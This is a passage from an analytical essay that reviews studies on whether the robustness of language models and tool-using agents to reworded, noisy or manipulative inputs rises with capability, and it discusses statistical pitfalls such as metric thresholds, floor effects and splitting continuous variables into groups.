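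Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that the suddenness came from the choice of metric. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of exact-match accuracy, which can change abruptly while the probability the model assigns to the right answer rises smoothly. The arithmetic is the same as for perturbed versions. If an answer has 24 words or symbols and only a perfect match counts as correct, accuracy follows the last row of the first table.

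*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the argument in a general form:

reported success rate = probability that Z > τ

Z is an underlying score that varies between outputs, and τ is the pass mark. If most outputs score just below τ, a small improvement in Z makes many of them pass.

The objection was narrower than the word "mirage" suggests. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues argued that an ability is no longer unpredictable if a smoother metric would have predicted it, and did not tell researchers to stop using discontinuous metrics. In robustness too, a threshold created by the score can have real consequences for users. If a company needs all 24 of its daily refunds handled correctly, an agent that is right on 90 percent of refunds will succeed on 8 percent of days, and one that is right on 99 percent will succeed on 79 percent of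 days. The company has reason to care about that jump, but the jump doesn't show that the agent changed in kind.

Du and colleagues tested this objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They scored copies of models saved during training on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. They measured accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the choices. All three measures began to improve only when the pre-training loss, the model's average error in predicting its training text, fell below a certain level. A pass mark can't explain this bend, because it also appears in the measures based on probabilities.

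Later work has found other jumps that smoother metrics don't remove. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes training runs that differ only in their random starting point (the seed), where some runs acquire the ability, others don't, and few fall in between. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cites sharp changes within a single training run, both in the losses on individual examples and in the model's internal representations. It concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported cases.

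That seems right, so nobody can dismiss a robustness threshold just because a score could have produced it. But the replies to Schaeffer and colleagues aren't evidence for such a threshold, since they are about whether models succeed as training proceeds and don't measure consistency under perturbation. Switching to a continuous metric is also harder with agents. On a multiple-choice question, testers can read the model's probability for each option, but they have to run an agent repeatedly to estimate how likely it is to complete a booking.

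### Chance baselines and a second score

The most direct baseline for 24 perturbed versions of a question is 24 reruns of the original. If a model succeeds on all 24 reruns for 30 percent of questions and on all 24 perturbed versions for 29 percent, the perturbations had almost no effect, even if 29 percent looks low. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare their results with a random baseline, which serves a related purpose but doesn't measure how often each model changes its answers when the wording stays the same.

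Rerunning a question 24 times is expensive, but extrapolating from a few reruns is risky. A model with a 95 percent chance of success on a question will succeed in all of five reruns 77 percent of the time. The tester would then estimate its success rate at 100 percent and predict that it succeeds on all 24 versions. If perturbation has no effect, the true chance of that is 29 percent, and the tester would wrongly attribute the difference to perturbation.

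Disagreement between pairs is cheaper to correct. The tester runs the original twice, counts how often the two answers differ, and subtracts that rate from the rate at which the original and a perturbed version differ:

effect of perturbation = disagreement(original, variant) − disagreement(original, rerun)

Two runs provide almost no information about a single question, but their average over many questions is unbiased. The result can still shrink near a ceiling, so it should appear next to the clean and perturbed success rates so that readers can calculate both kinds of degradation.

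Reporting all-variants agreement alongside the pairwise rate helps show whether a threshold comes from the choice of score. If pairwise disagreement falls steadily with capability but all-variants agreement rises suddenly, the requirement of unanimity is the likely cause. The tester can confirm this without new runs by rescoring the same answers on random subsets of 3, 6 and 12 of the 24 versions. Under the chance calculation, the success rate at which half the questions pass on every version is 79 percent for 3 versions, 89 percent for 6, 94 percent for 12 and 97 percent for all 24. A threshold in the models themselves should not move as the number of versions changes.

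## Single questions show a nearly linear relation

The best evidence for a straight line comes from single questions, which a model answers in one step without tools. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues took 100 questions from each of six datasets and gave 24 versions of each question to nine open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download). They fitted a straight line to consistency against accuracy for all 54 model-dataset pairs. Its slope is 1.05, and accuracy explains 92.4 percent of the variance in consistency.

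In all six datasets, the model chooses from a fixed set of answers. The datasets are IMDB, BoolQ, MMLU, GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and RewardBench, which asks which of two replies is better. The 24 versions are all the combinations of two phrasings, two or four worked examples, two temperature settings and three noise conditions. A noisy prompt might have tabs instead of spaces, or random characters at its beginning and end.

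The models were much more consistent than if each answer were an independent draw at the model's average accuracy. They exceeded this chance baseline by an average of 43.4 points on IMDB and 62.9 points on BoolQ. On the other four datasets the baseline is practically zero, so almost any consistency exceeds it.

The 24 versions also had almost no effect on average accuracy. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that phrasing, examples, noise and temperature each explained no more than about half a percent of the variation in correctness on any dataset. Individual answers still changed, so the gains and losses must have nearly cancelled out. A tester who measured only a drop in average accuracy would have called these models robust.

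### Differences between datasets carry most of the fit

The 54 points come from nine models tested on only six datasets. Differences between datasets account for 87 percent of the variance in the published accuracies, and differences between models on the same dataset account for the other 13 percent. Accuracy averages 97 percent on IMDB and 45 percent on GPQA, while the nine models are within two percentage points of each other on IMDB.

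This matters because a line can fit all the points well even if it is useless for comparing models. Suppose that all nine models were equally consistent on each dataset, whatever their accuracy. A buyer choosing a model for one task would learn nothing about consistency from the accuracy scores. But if the dataset averages lay on a straight line, accuracy would still explain 87 percent of the variance in consistency across the 54 points.

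The reported 92.4 percent is above that limit, so more accurate models tend to be steadier on the same dataset, at least when the six datasets are pooled. But this tendency may depend on very few points. The two gpt-oss models score 66 and 68 percent on GPQA, where no other model exceeds 46, and they also lead on MMLU-Pro. Their four points on these two datasets account for 57 percent of the variance in accuracy within datasets. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues publish the accuracy of every model on every dataset in a table but show the matching consistency only in figures, so it is hard to refit the line for each dataset separately.

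Some results fall far from the line. A typical result is about six points of consistency away from it, judging by the slope, the variance explained and the published accuracies. The 22-point gap between the two gpt-oss models on BoolQ is much larger than that. On MMLU, the same two models differ in accuracy by six points, so the line predicts a difference in consistency of about six points, but Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report a 40 percent difference.

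A less accurate model can be more consistent. Llama 4 Scout has 88 percent accuracy on BoolQ and a consistency of about 75 percent, calculated from its reported margin over the chance baseline. gpt-oss-20b is 94 percent accurate, but its consistency is 19 points lower. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues accept that models differ in inherent robustness but consider these differences modest beside the overall trend. That is fair for someone deciding which tasks are safe to automate, but a 22-point gap is probably more important than the trend to someone choosing between two models for one task.

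### How a line can fit a claim about mastery

The straight line is compatible with the claim that robustness emerges with mastery if "mastered" means the upper end of the line. A model with 97 percent accuracy is then very consistent and one with 90 percent only slightly less so, with no jump between them for the word "emerges" to describe.

There is some sign that the relation steepens at high accuracy. Adding the average margins to the chance baselines gives a consistency of about 78 percent on BoolQ, at 92 percent accuracy, and about 87 percent on IMDB, at 97 percent accuracy. Between these two datasets, consistency rises by about two points for each point of accuracy, compared with 1.05 for the fitted line. Above 97 percent accuracy it must rise even faster, because a model that answers every version correctly is consistent on 100 percent of the questions. A line with the fitted slope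 through the IMDB average would reach only 91 percent consistency at perfect accuracy.

The last part of this rise follows from the definitions, and two dataset averages are too few to establish the rest. Still, the relation can't be entirely linear. A straight line fits well from about 35 to 97 percent accuracy but underestimates robustness above that range, where a company would want its model to be.

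Thresholds on individual questions could also produce a straight line overall if the questions vary evenly in difficulty. But results for single questions suggest that these thresholds aren't sharp. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated how much correctness varies across the 24 versions of each question. On the datasets where models do well, correctness varies little for most questions and a lot for a small minority. On the harder datasets, the distribution of this variation is flatter, so more questions have a mix of right and wrong answers. If models went abruptly from failing a question to solving every version of it, such mixes would be rare on every dataset.

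### Size and sensitivity to rewording

Other researchers have tested whether larger models are less sensitive to rewording. Size is only a rough measure of capability, but these studies compare many models on the same benchmark, so the objection about datasets doesn't apply to them.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, compared 23 models with about 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. They replaced words with synonyms in one set of tests and changed sentence structure in another, for example from active to passive. On MMLU, the accuracy lost to synonyms rose with the logarithm of model size, with a correlation of 0.84. On SQuAD, where models find answers in Wikipedia passages, the correlation was −0.47, and on AMEGA, a set of open-ended clinical questions, it was −0.67. They conclude that larger models are not consistently more robust and that the effect of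 size depends on the task.

The MMLU result depends heavily on the choice of score. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25 percent. The smallest model scored 13.3 percent on the original questions and the next weakest scored 25.7 percent, so they had almost no accuracy above guessing to lose. The table groups all 23 models by original score. The last two columns show the loss divided by the model's margin over guessing.

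| Original MMLU score | Models | Points lost, synonyms | Points lost, sentence structure | Share of margin lost, synonyms | Share of margin lost, sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–26% | 2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | – | – |
| 39–58% | 3 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 19% | 5.3% |
| 62–70% | 6 | 8.7 | 1.8 | 21% | 4.5% |
| 71–77% | 4 | 9.0 | 1.9 | 18% | 3.8% |
| 80–86% | 8 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 16% | 3.4% |

Better models lose more points but a smaller share of their score above chance. Measured by that share, sensitivity to sentence structure falls gradually from group to group, with no jump. Sensitivity to synonyms falls only slightly and less regularly. This is modest evidence for a gradual relation. Because the results come from a single benchmark, differences between datasets can't explain the pattern.

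The synonym test can also replace established names that help a model recognize the answer. In an example from Kostić and colleagues, the question is which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more than others for survival, and the correct option changes from the theory's name, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities". Larger models probably know more such names, so part of their extra loss may come from being unable to use that knowledge. Changing the sentence structure is the fairer test because it keeps the original terms, and it lowers scores by only 1.64 points on average, compared with 7.72 for synonyms.

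A much smaller change also gave mixed results. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, added one word to the end of 900 questions from three benchmarks. An irrelevant word such as "banana" cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 25 percent of its original value and the larger Qwen2.5-7B's by 10 percent. By the same measure, the one-billion-parameter Llama model lost 10 percent and the eight-billion-parameter one lost 13 percent. However, the smaller Llama had only 11 percent accuracy to begin with, and its loss was not statistically significant.

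Overall accuracy didn't reliably predict the losses either. Gemini-2.5-Flash started at 59 percent and lost 22 percent of that, while Llama-3-8B started at 29 percent and lost 13 percent. All these figures come from a format that limited the model to a single token (a word or part of a word). When Shimgekar and colleagues allowed free-form answers, the effects shrank and most were no longer significant. Much of the apparent fragility may therefore come from making models answer without writing out their reasoning.

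Models of nearly the same size can also differ widely in robustness. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) gave three models with seven or eight billion parameters 677 pairs of arithmetic problems from GSM8K. The second problem in each pair had different character names or a different number format, such as "5 dollars" instead of "$5". They counted a flip when a model solved the original and failed the variant. Mistral-7B flipped on 45.1 percent of the pairs, Llama-3-8B on 33.5 percent and Qwen2.5-7B on 28.8 percent.

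Changing number formats caused about twice as many flips as changing names in all three models. Parameter count can't explain the gap between Mistral and Qwen, because both have seven billion parameters. Han and colleagues say they don't know how the flip rate changes with scale. A model's accuracy also limits its flip rate, because it can't flip on a problem it originally failed. A comparison with much weaker models would need to account for this limit.

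### Simple questions in Humanity's First Exam

If mastery brings robustness, leading models should answer very simple questions correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark Google DeepMind released in November 2026, comes close to testing this. It has 544 prompts that most people can easily solve, arranged in 136 families of four closely related prompts. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

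Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. Given four chances, they succeeded at least once in every family. But when they had to succeed every time, they passed an average of 85.8 percent of the families, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. On average, each of the five therefore failed at least once in about 19 of the 136 families.

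These results look very similar to those for IMDB, where models with 95 to 97 percent accuracy were consistent on 81 to 94 percent of the reviews. In both cases, 97 percent accuracy still leaves a noticeable share of items on which the model sometimes fails, so it isn't proof of mastery. The results are still compatible with a line that gets steeper near 100 percent.

The errors also cluster in a similar way. A model that fails 4 percent of single attempts could fail at most 16 percent of the four-prompt families if it tried each prompt once. One of the five models failed 19.5 percent, so the strict score must involve more than one attempt per prompt. If a model must answer each of the four prompts correctly four times to pass a family, a model with an independent 97 percent chance on every attempt would pass 61 percent of the families. The leading models did much better than that, so their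 errors probably concentrate on certain families.

The benchmark tests the claim by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues at most indirectly, because the prompts in a family are related tasks rather than rewordings of one task. A model that counts four mugs correctly in one picture and then miscounts in another has failed at a similar task, but it may not be inconsistent in the sense of changing its answer to the same question.

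The other reason is how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. Each family began with a prompt on which at least one of five models from an earlier panel had made a mistake in four attempts. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to an ordinary reader. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the resulting failure rate probably overstates how often models fail on simple questions in general.

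Visual perception accounts for 73 percent of the remaining wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helps far less there than on text and symbols. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did not test visual perception, because their six datasets contain only text. The challenge from Humanity's First Exam is therefore weaker for written questions than its headline figures suggest.

The benchmark shows that solving a task at least once is a poor sign of reliability. Twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each succeeded at least once in 98.5 to 100 percent of families, but the share in which they succeeded every time ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 percent.

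Kelly and colleagues used only single-turn tasks so that the results would reflect the model and not its tools or scaffold. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also used no tools. Neither experiment includes errors that carry over from one step to the next, such as when an agent misreads a search result and bases its next ten steps on the mistake.

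## Agents using tools show a weak and uneven relation

An agent that works in steps can get the final answer wrong because it missed one number. Xu and colleagues deleted the acquirer's trading multiple from the notes for the acquisition task, which the agent had solved with the notes intact. The multiple still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open, but the agent searched the deck only for the target's earnings. It decided that an instruction to hold the acquirer's multiples constant was irrelevant, multiplied the earnings by the purchase multiple and reported 2,097 million dollars. This is the price of the target rather than the value that the acquisition adds.

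More capable agents might be better at noticing such gaps, and robustness would then rise with capability here too. All ten models Xu and colleagues tested lost performance on both benchmarks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative drop of 21.8 percent, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative drop of 26.4 percent.

Models that rank higher on the general capability index tended to lose less, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant on either benchmark. In the published scores, the rank correlation between the index and robustness is about 0.30 on APEX-Agents and 0.36 on Toolathlon. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the test could easily miss a moderate relation.

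The three models that score at least 60 on the index, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3, lost an average of 8 percent on APEX-Agents and 17 percent on Toolathlon. The other seven lost an average of 27 and 35 percent. Qwen3.8-Max, just below the top three at 58, lost more than 40 percent on both. This gap could reflect a threshold, but a straight-line relation with this much scatter could also produce it.

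### Task scores and the general index give different answers

The result changes if capability means the model's score on the same benchmark's undisturbed tasks. The table gives ordinary correlations across the ten models, calculated from the published scores.

| Correlation between | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| Relative degradation and general index | −0.28 | −0.38 |
| Relative degradation and clean score | 0.06 | −0.85 |
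| General index and clean score | 0.21 | 0.43 |

On Toolathlon, models that solved more of the original tasks lost a much smaller share of their score. The scoring doesn't seem to explain this. Noise in the clean scores would have the opposite effect, making stronger models appear to lose a larger share. A disturbance that divides every model's odds of success by the same factor would make stronger models lose a smaller share, but the difference would be too small. If the factor matched the average loss, a model with a clean score of 12 percent would lose about 30 percent of it, and a model at 34 percent would lose about 24 percent. The three models with clean scores of 12 to 16 percent actually lost 41 to 56 percent, and the model at 34 percent lost 13 percent.

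The index seems to predict degradation poorly on Toolathlon mainly because it is a poor guide to which models can do Toolathlon tasks. If it were related to degradation only through the clean score, the expected correlation would be 0.43 × −0.85, or about −0.37, nearly the same as the −0.38 in the table. A buyer who already has a model's clean Toolathlon score would probably learn little more about its degradation from the index.

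On APEX-Agents, the clean score does not predict relative loss, but this result depends on two models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score and the largest relative loss, while Kimi-K3 had the lowest clean score and the smallest relative loss. The correlation is −0.34 without Kimi-K3 and −0.78 without both models. Nothing in the results justifies excluding either one, and excluding points that don't fit can easily produce a trend. But because the correlation changes so much without these two models, it can't rule out many possible relations between clean score and relative loss.

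Kimi-K3 ranks first of ten models in robustness on APEX-Agents because its score fell only from 40.0 to 39.0, but seven models scored higher on the disturbed tasks. A company that expects messy inputs would be better off with Claude Opus 5, which lost 15.8 percent but still scored 68.2.

### How far 25 tasks can go

Toolathlon grades each task as passed or failed, so these percentages come from small counts. Qwen3.8-Max solved three of 25 clean tasks and 7.1 percent of the disturbed ones, a relative degradation of 41 percent. Its degradation would have been 11 percent if it had solved two clean tasks and 56 percent if it had solved four. A difference of one clean task could therefore make it rank as the most or least robust model on the benchmark.

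The disturbed scores come from up to 300 runs per model, so a single outcome affects them less, but they cover the same 25 tasks. Xu and colleagues kept only the Toolathlon tasks whose clean run and all twelve disturbed runs finished within their computing budget. This excluded 54 of the benchmark's 79 tasks, probably the longer ones, where an error can affect more later steps.

GPT-5.6-Sol's clean Toolathlon score is 34.0 percent, which isn't possible with a single pass-or-fail run on each of 25 tasks. The nearest possible scores are 32 and 36 percent. This model's score therefore appears to come from a different number of runs, though the two-point discrepancy is too small to affect the correlation much.

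### Different disturbances test different skills

The ten models' losses on the two benchmarks are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.05. This is partly because the benchmarks expose different weaknesses, and noise may also contribute.

Xu and colleagues altered four inputs, namely the user's request, the written procedure for the task, the conversation history and the tool descriptions. In each, they removed needed information, added irrelevant information or introduced an error. Only five models had separate results for every combination of input and change. On APEX-Agents, several combinations involving procedures or irrelevant information did similar damage. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other combination.

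So the strong correlation on Toolathlon may largely reflect skill at asking the user for missing details, not steadiness under rewording.

The size of a change to the text is a poor guide to how much harm it does. For Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description to make it false lowered success by 21.1 points, while adding a fake tool lowered it by 4.3 and removing a tool lowered it by 5.3. Each figure comes from about 20 cases. Xu and colleagues suggest that a missing tool is easy to notice, whereas a tool with a false description still runs and raises no error.

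The agent rarely flagged a problem. In 27 of the 30 runs where DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after succeeding on the clean task, it never said that a value or conclusion might be mistaken. It didn't raise the possibility in any of the 30 that someone had altered the input, and in 13 it accepted a corrupted value and carried it through to the answer. These failures all come from one model, so they don't show whether stronger models flag problems more often.

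Rabanser and colleagues found an equally uneven pattern with gentler disturbances. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the version they used has 26 airline tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and code. Most models performed nearly as well with tool faults or changed data formats as without them. The models differed much more in how well they handled reworded instructions.

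The fault test was mild, which may explain why broken tools hurt agents less than casually worded requests did. According to the published outline of the code, the test software selected 20 percent of tool calls for a fault, then retried each one up to three times, with success probabilities of 30, 50 and 70 percent. All three attempts fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5 percent. Only about 2 percent of the agent's calls would therefore have failed, and an agent that made 20 calls would have met no fault in about 65 percent of runs, so near-perfect scores on this test are weak evidence that agents handle broken tools well.

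The rewording test is also flawed because a rewording can make a question easier. One example question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and asks about Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. If many rewordings did this, the test would overstate robustness.

Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench, where it had little effect on most leading models. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to the freedom that GAIA gives an agent. In τ-bench's customer service tasks, a misread request still leads to one of a few valid actions, but on the open web it can start a different search. If they are right, tractability depends on the structure of the environment as well as the difficulty of the tasks, and an agent can look robust because a tightly structured environment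 leaves it few ways to go wrong.

GAIA also sorts its tasks into three levels of difficulty. If robustness depended on capability relative to difficulty, agents should be less robust at the harder levels. Robustness to faults and format changes stayed about the same across levels, but most scores were close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference.

### Reliability improves more slowly than accuracy

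Rabanser and colleagues studied two years of model releases and found that accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability scores improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. They conclude that capability gains alone don't make agents reliable.

This is a fair warning to buyers, but it is weaker evidence about robustness than it seems. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and the rest covers consistency across repeated runs and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Two of the three robustness components were already near their maximum, so they could hardly have risen however much the models improved. For robustness to rewording, Rabanser and colleagues report modest improvements in the latest leading models, with large differences between models, which is compatible with a gradual rise.

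Smaller models were often at least as consistent across repeated runs as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can attempt a task in more ways. The study's consistency score is also high for models that fail every time, which probably favours weak models on hard tasks.

### Shopping agents rise from zero

The clearest candidate for a threshold comes from a study of online shopping. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated marketplaces and gave agents requests for which exactly one product meets every requirement and is best on every stated preference. The disturbed version of each marketplace promotes six other products. It places them at the top of the results, adds discount badges or low-stock notices, and reveals part of the price late. The catalogue and product facts stay the same, so this counts as a perturbation,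 though a more hostile one than a paraphrase.

Five models from different developers bought the best product in 78.6 percent of attempts without the steering and 17.3 percent with it. Li and colleagues then compared GPT models on 20 tasks in a simulated general store, with three attempts at each. The table gives results with the steering on. The graded score ranges from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for a product that meets all the requirements but isn't the best.

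| Model and reasoning effort | Best product | Promoted product | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low | 0% | 91.7% | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.5, low | 11.7% | 80.0% | 0.207 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 50.0% | 46.7% | 0.546 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 48.3% | 48.3% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, low | 51.7% | 38.3% | 0.549 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, high | 90.0% | 8.3% | 0.914 |

The smaller GPT-5 versions, mini and nano, also scored 0 percent, as did the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Seen this way, robustness stays at zero for several models and then rises sharply.

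However, a floor effect could hide earlier progress. The odds of buying the best product rose about eightfold from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6-Sol at low effort, and about eightfold again from low to high effort in GPT-5.6-Sol. If GPT-5's odds were likewise one-eighth of GPT-5.5's, it would buy the best product 1.6 percent of the time and have about a 38 percent chance of no successes in 60 attempts. A smooth S-curve, on which each step multiplies the odds by the same factor, could therefore easily produce the zeros.

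The other two scores don't settle the question. The graded score should show partial progress, but it mostly repeats the first column. When these models failed to buy the best product, their purchases averaged only 0.05 to 0.14 on this score, with no clear improvement from one generation to the next. For GPT-5, purchases of promoted products are near 100 percent, which again leaves little room to see a difference between weak models.

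It is also unclear which measure of capability a threshold would apply to. Li and colleagues order the models by generation and effort, without a capability score to show how far apart they are. The tested versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are eight months apart, and the comparison leaves out models from that period, such as GPT-5.2. If robustness rose gradually across the missing models, the rise would look like a jump between the tested ones.

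Models can have a success rate of zero for different reasons. GPT-5.6-Luna, the smallest model in its generation, also never bought the best product, but it chose a promoted one in only 13.3 percent of attempts. Li and colleagues conclude that it failed for reasons unrelated to steering. The GPT-5 versions bought promoted products more than 90 percent of the time, so steering probably affected them. But the published results don't include their success rates without steering, so it isn't clear how often they would have found the best product otherwise.

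How well an agent does in a neutral shop is a poor guide to how well it resists manipulation. Grok-4.3 and GPT-5.6-Sol, both at low effort, had graded scores of 0.914 and 0.928 without steering, but 0.154 and 0.599 with it. Kimi-K2.6 had the highest score without steering, 0.970, and fell to 0.341 with it. If there is a threshold, it can't be a simple cutoff in the score without steering.

### The rise moves with the task and the scaffold

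GPT-5.6-Sol at high effort did not stay robust to steering when Li and colleagues repeated the shopping test with 2,112 products per task instead of about 70. Without steering, it still bought the best product 90 percent of the time. With steering, it failed in all 50 attempts, each time stopping on the first of 88 pages of results. A model that had passed a general threshold should have stayed robust, since the task was similar and the steering was of the same kind as before. Any threshold GPT-5.6-Sol had passed in the small shop therefore depended on how far it had to search.

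Changing the scaffold had a similarly large effect. Li and colleagues added a fixed written version of the user's requirements to the browser software that ran the agents, along with a tool that checks whether the search is complete before a purchase. In the small shop, GPT-5.6-Terra at low effort rose from 11.7 to 66.7 percent, above GPT-5.6-Sol's 51.7 percent at the same effort with the ordinary scaffold. In the large shop, GPT-5.6-Sol at high effort rose from 0 to 80 percent. Putting the same advice in the prompt helped much less, with results of 30.0 and 13.3 percent.

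Both results fit the idea that success depends on the model's ability plus the scaffold's contribution minus the task's difficulty. They also show how much researchers can miss by using only one scaffold. Xu and colleagues ran everything in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, which may suit GPT-5.6-Sol better than competing models. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per benchmark.

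The better scaffold helped the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B only slightly, raising its score from 0 to 4.2 percent on 16 of the small-shop tasks. This also fits an S-curve, which is nearly flat at the bottom.

Even GPT-5.6-Sol at high effort was sensitive to word order. In the large shop, Li and colleagues asked for products using two equally important preferences, such as low weight and long battery life, then swapped their order. Of the products it inspected, the agent bought the one that was best on the first-mentioned preference in 45 of 50 attempts with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. It treated the order as a ranking, which the user had not given. Some of this may be sensible guessing, since a user could reasonably put the more important preference first. But the effect of rewording is large for a model that looked robust in the small shop.

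### Size is a poor substitute for capability

In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) measured capability by number of parameters, the most convenient measure for open-weight models. They gave seven models 19 science and mathematics problems and changed each problem in seven ways, for example by paraphrasing it, reordering the facts or setting it in a business context. They call the models agents, but the models had no tools, so the test is closer to the single-question studies.

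The paper's main finding is that smaller models are more stable, based on three pairs of models from the same family. A response counts as stable if its score changes by less than 0.05.

| Family | Smaller model: stable responses, average change | Larger model: stable responses, average change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (30B, 235B) | 79.6%, 0.049 | 69.7%, 0.072 |
| Hermes-4 (70B, 405B) | 50.7%, 0.086 | 67.1%, 0.109 |
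| gpt-oss (20B, 120B) | 27.0%, 0.211 | 64.5%, 0.143 |

The smaller model is steadier on both measures only in the Qwen3 pair. In the gpt-oss pair, the larger model is clearly steadier, and in the Hermes pair, each model is steadier on one measure. These results support the claim that size doesn't predict robustness, but not the stronger claim that robustness falls with size.

The score is also a problem because it measures how closely the text of a solution resembles a reference solution, not whether the answer is correct. A model that changes its style of explanation would look unstable even if it always reached the right number. De Zarzà and colleagues ran each version once with random sampling on, so they can't separate the effect of rewording from ordinary variation. They also limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1.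 The largest drops came from adding a contrasting scenario, one of the seven changes, which by their own account doesn't strictly preserve the meaning.

In the shopping tests, the effect of model size depended on the generation. At low effort, the three sizes of GPT-5.6 bought the best product in 0, 11.7 and 51.7 percent of attempts. All three sizes of the older GPT-5 scored zero at that effort level, so testing only that generation would have shown no relation between size and performance.

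### The results side by side

No two of these studies used the same measures of both capability and robustness, so differences in the shape of the relation may come from the measures rather than the agents. The table includes the single-question study by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues for comparison.

| Study | Capability measure | Robustness measure | Models | Shape found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, single questions | Accuracy on the same questions | Same answer on all 24 versions | 9 | Nearly straight line, mostly from differences between datasets |
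| Xu and colleagues, APEX-Agents | General index; clean score | Relative degradation | 10 | Weak rise with the index, none with the clean score |
| Xu and colleagues, Toolathlon | General index; clean score | Relative degradation | 10 | Weak rise with the index, strong rise with the clean score |
| Li and colleagues, small general store | Model generation, size and reasoning effort | Best product bought despite steering | 9, in 13 configurations | Flat at zero, then steep; a threshold or an S-curve |
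| Rabanser and colleagues | Release date; benchmark accuracy | Accuracy kept under faults, format changes and rewording | 15 | Near the ceiling for faults and formats, uneven for rewording |
| de Zarzà and colleagues | Number of parameters | Change in similarity to a reference solution | 7 | No consistent relation |

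## Telling a threshold from a line with few models

Strong models will average higher than weak ones whether robustness rises through a threshold or in a straight line, so comparing the two averages, as researchers often do, can't reveal a threshold. Suppose ten models have accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and each model's consistency equals its accuracy, so the relation is exactly linear, with no threshold. The five weaker models average 0.3 in consistency and the five stronger ones 0.8. The difference of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.1, which gives t = 5 and a p-value of about 0.001.

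It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and take a significant slope as evidence of a straight line. If the five weaker models all had a consistency of 0 and the five stronger ones all had 1, a straight line fitted to them would still have a significant slope, again with t = 5. *Noise-Response Calibration* (Khomiakov and Frellsen, 2026) uses a slope test to check whether an AI judge gets worse as its input gets noisier, and notes that a significant slope is consistent with steady deterioration but not equivalent to it.

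### What a split hides and what it invents

Comparing two groups gives only two averages, and a straight line fits any two points. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* points out that using two groups makes it impossible to detect a non-linear relationship.

Morera, Dane'el and colleagues (2023), in *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research*, show how much information splitting a continuous variable into groups can lose in real data. They tested 612 people on health literacy (scored from 0 to 9) and on how accurately they read nutrition labels. Accuracy rose with literacy up to a score of about 5, levelled off at 6 and 7, and fell at 8 and 9. When they split people into low and high literacy, the bend disappeared and literacy explained 2.0 percent of the variance in accuracy instead of 8.8 percent. The loss is usually smaller. In an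 example from *Checking assumptions*, splitting a variable at its median loses as much statistical power as discarding 36 percent of the data.

Choosing the cut after seeing the results is worse. *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints* (Altman, 1998) describes cancer studies that tried every possible cut on a tumour marker and kept the one with the lowest p-value. This raises the false-positive rate from 5 percent to about 40 percent, and a reported p of 0.002 is equivalent to 0.05 after correction for the search. A recent brain tumour study, *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, did this deliberately to demonstrate the problem. In one group of patients, the best cut gave p = 0.0041, which rose to 0.094 after correction. In another, the best cut made high levels of the same marker look protective instead of harmful.

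Splitting results by two variables can mislead in a similar way. Suppose weak models are 50 percent consistent on hard tasks, and a strong model and a tractable task each add ten points. Strong models on tractable tasks then reach 70 percent, while the other three combinations average 56.7. The two effects simply add, but the 13.3-point gap could be mistaken for a special regime for capable models on tractable tasks. A test for such a regime should check whether strong models gain more over weak ones on tractable tasks than on hard ones, and here they gain ten points on both. *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization* warns that even this comparison can go wrong if the groups come from cutting continuous variables.

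### Comparing the shapes directly

The better approach is to fit each candidate shape to all the models and compare how well they do. A more flexible shape always fits at least as well as a simpler one that it contains, so the comparison has to charge for extra constants. Two common measures do this:

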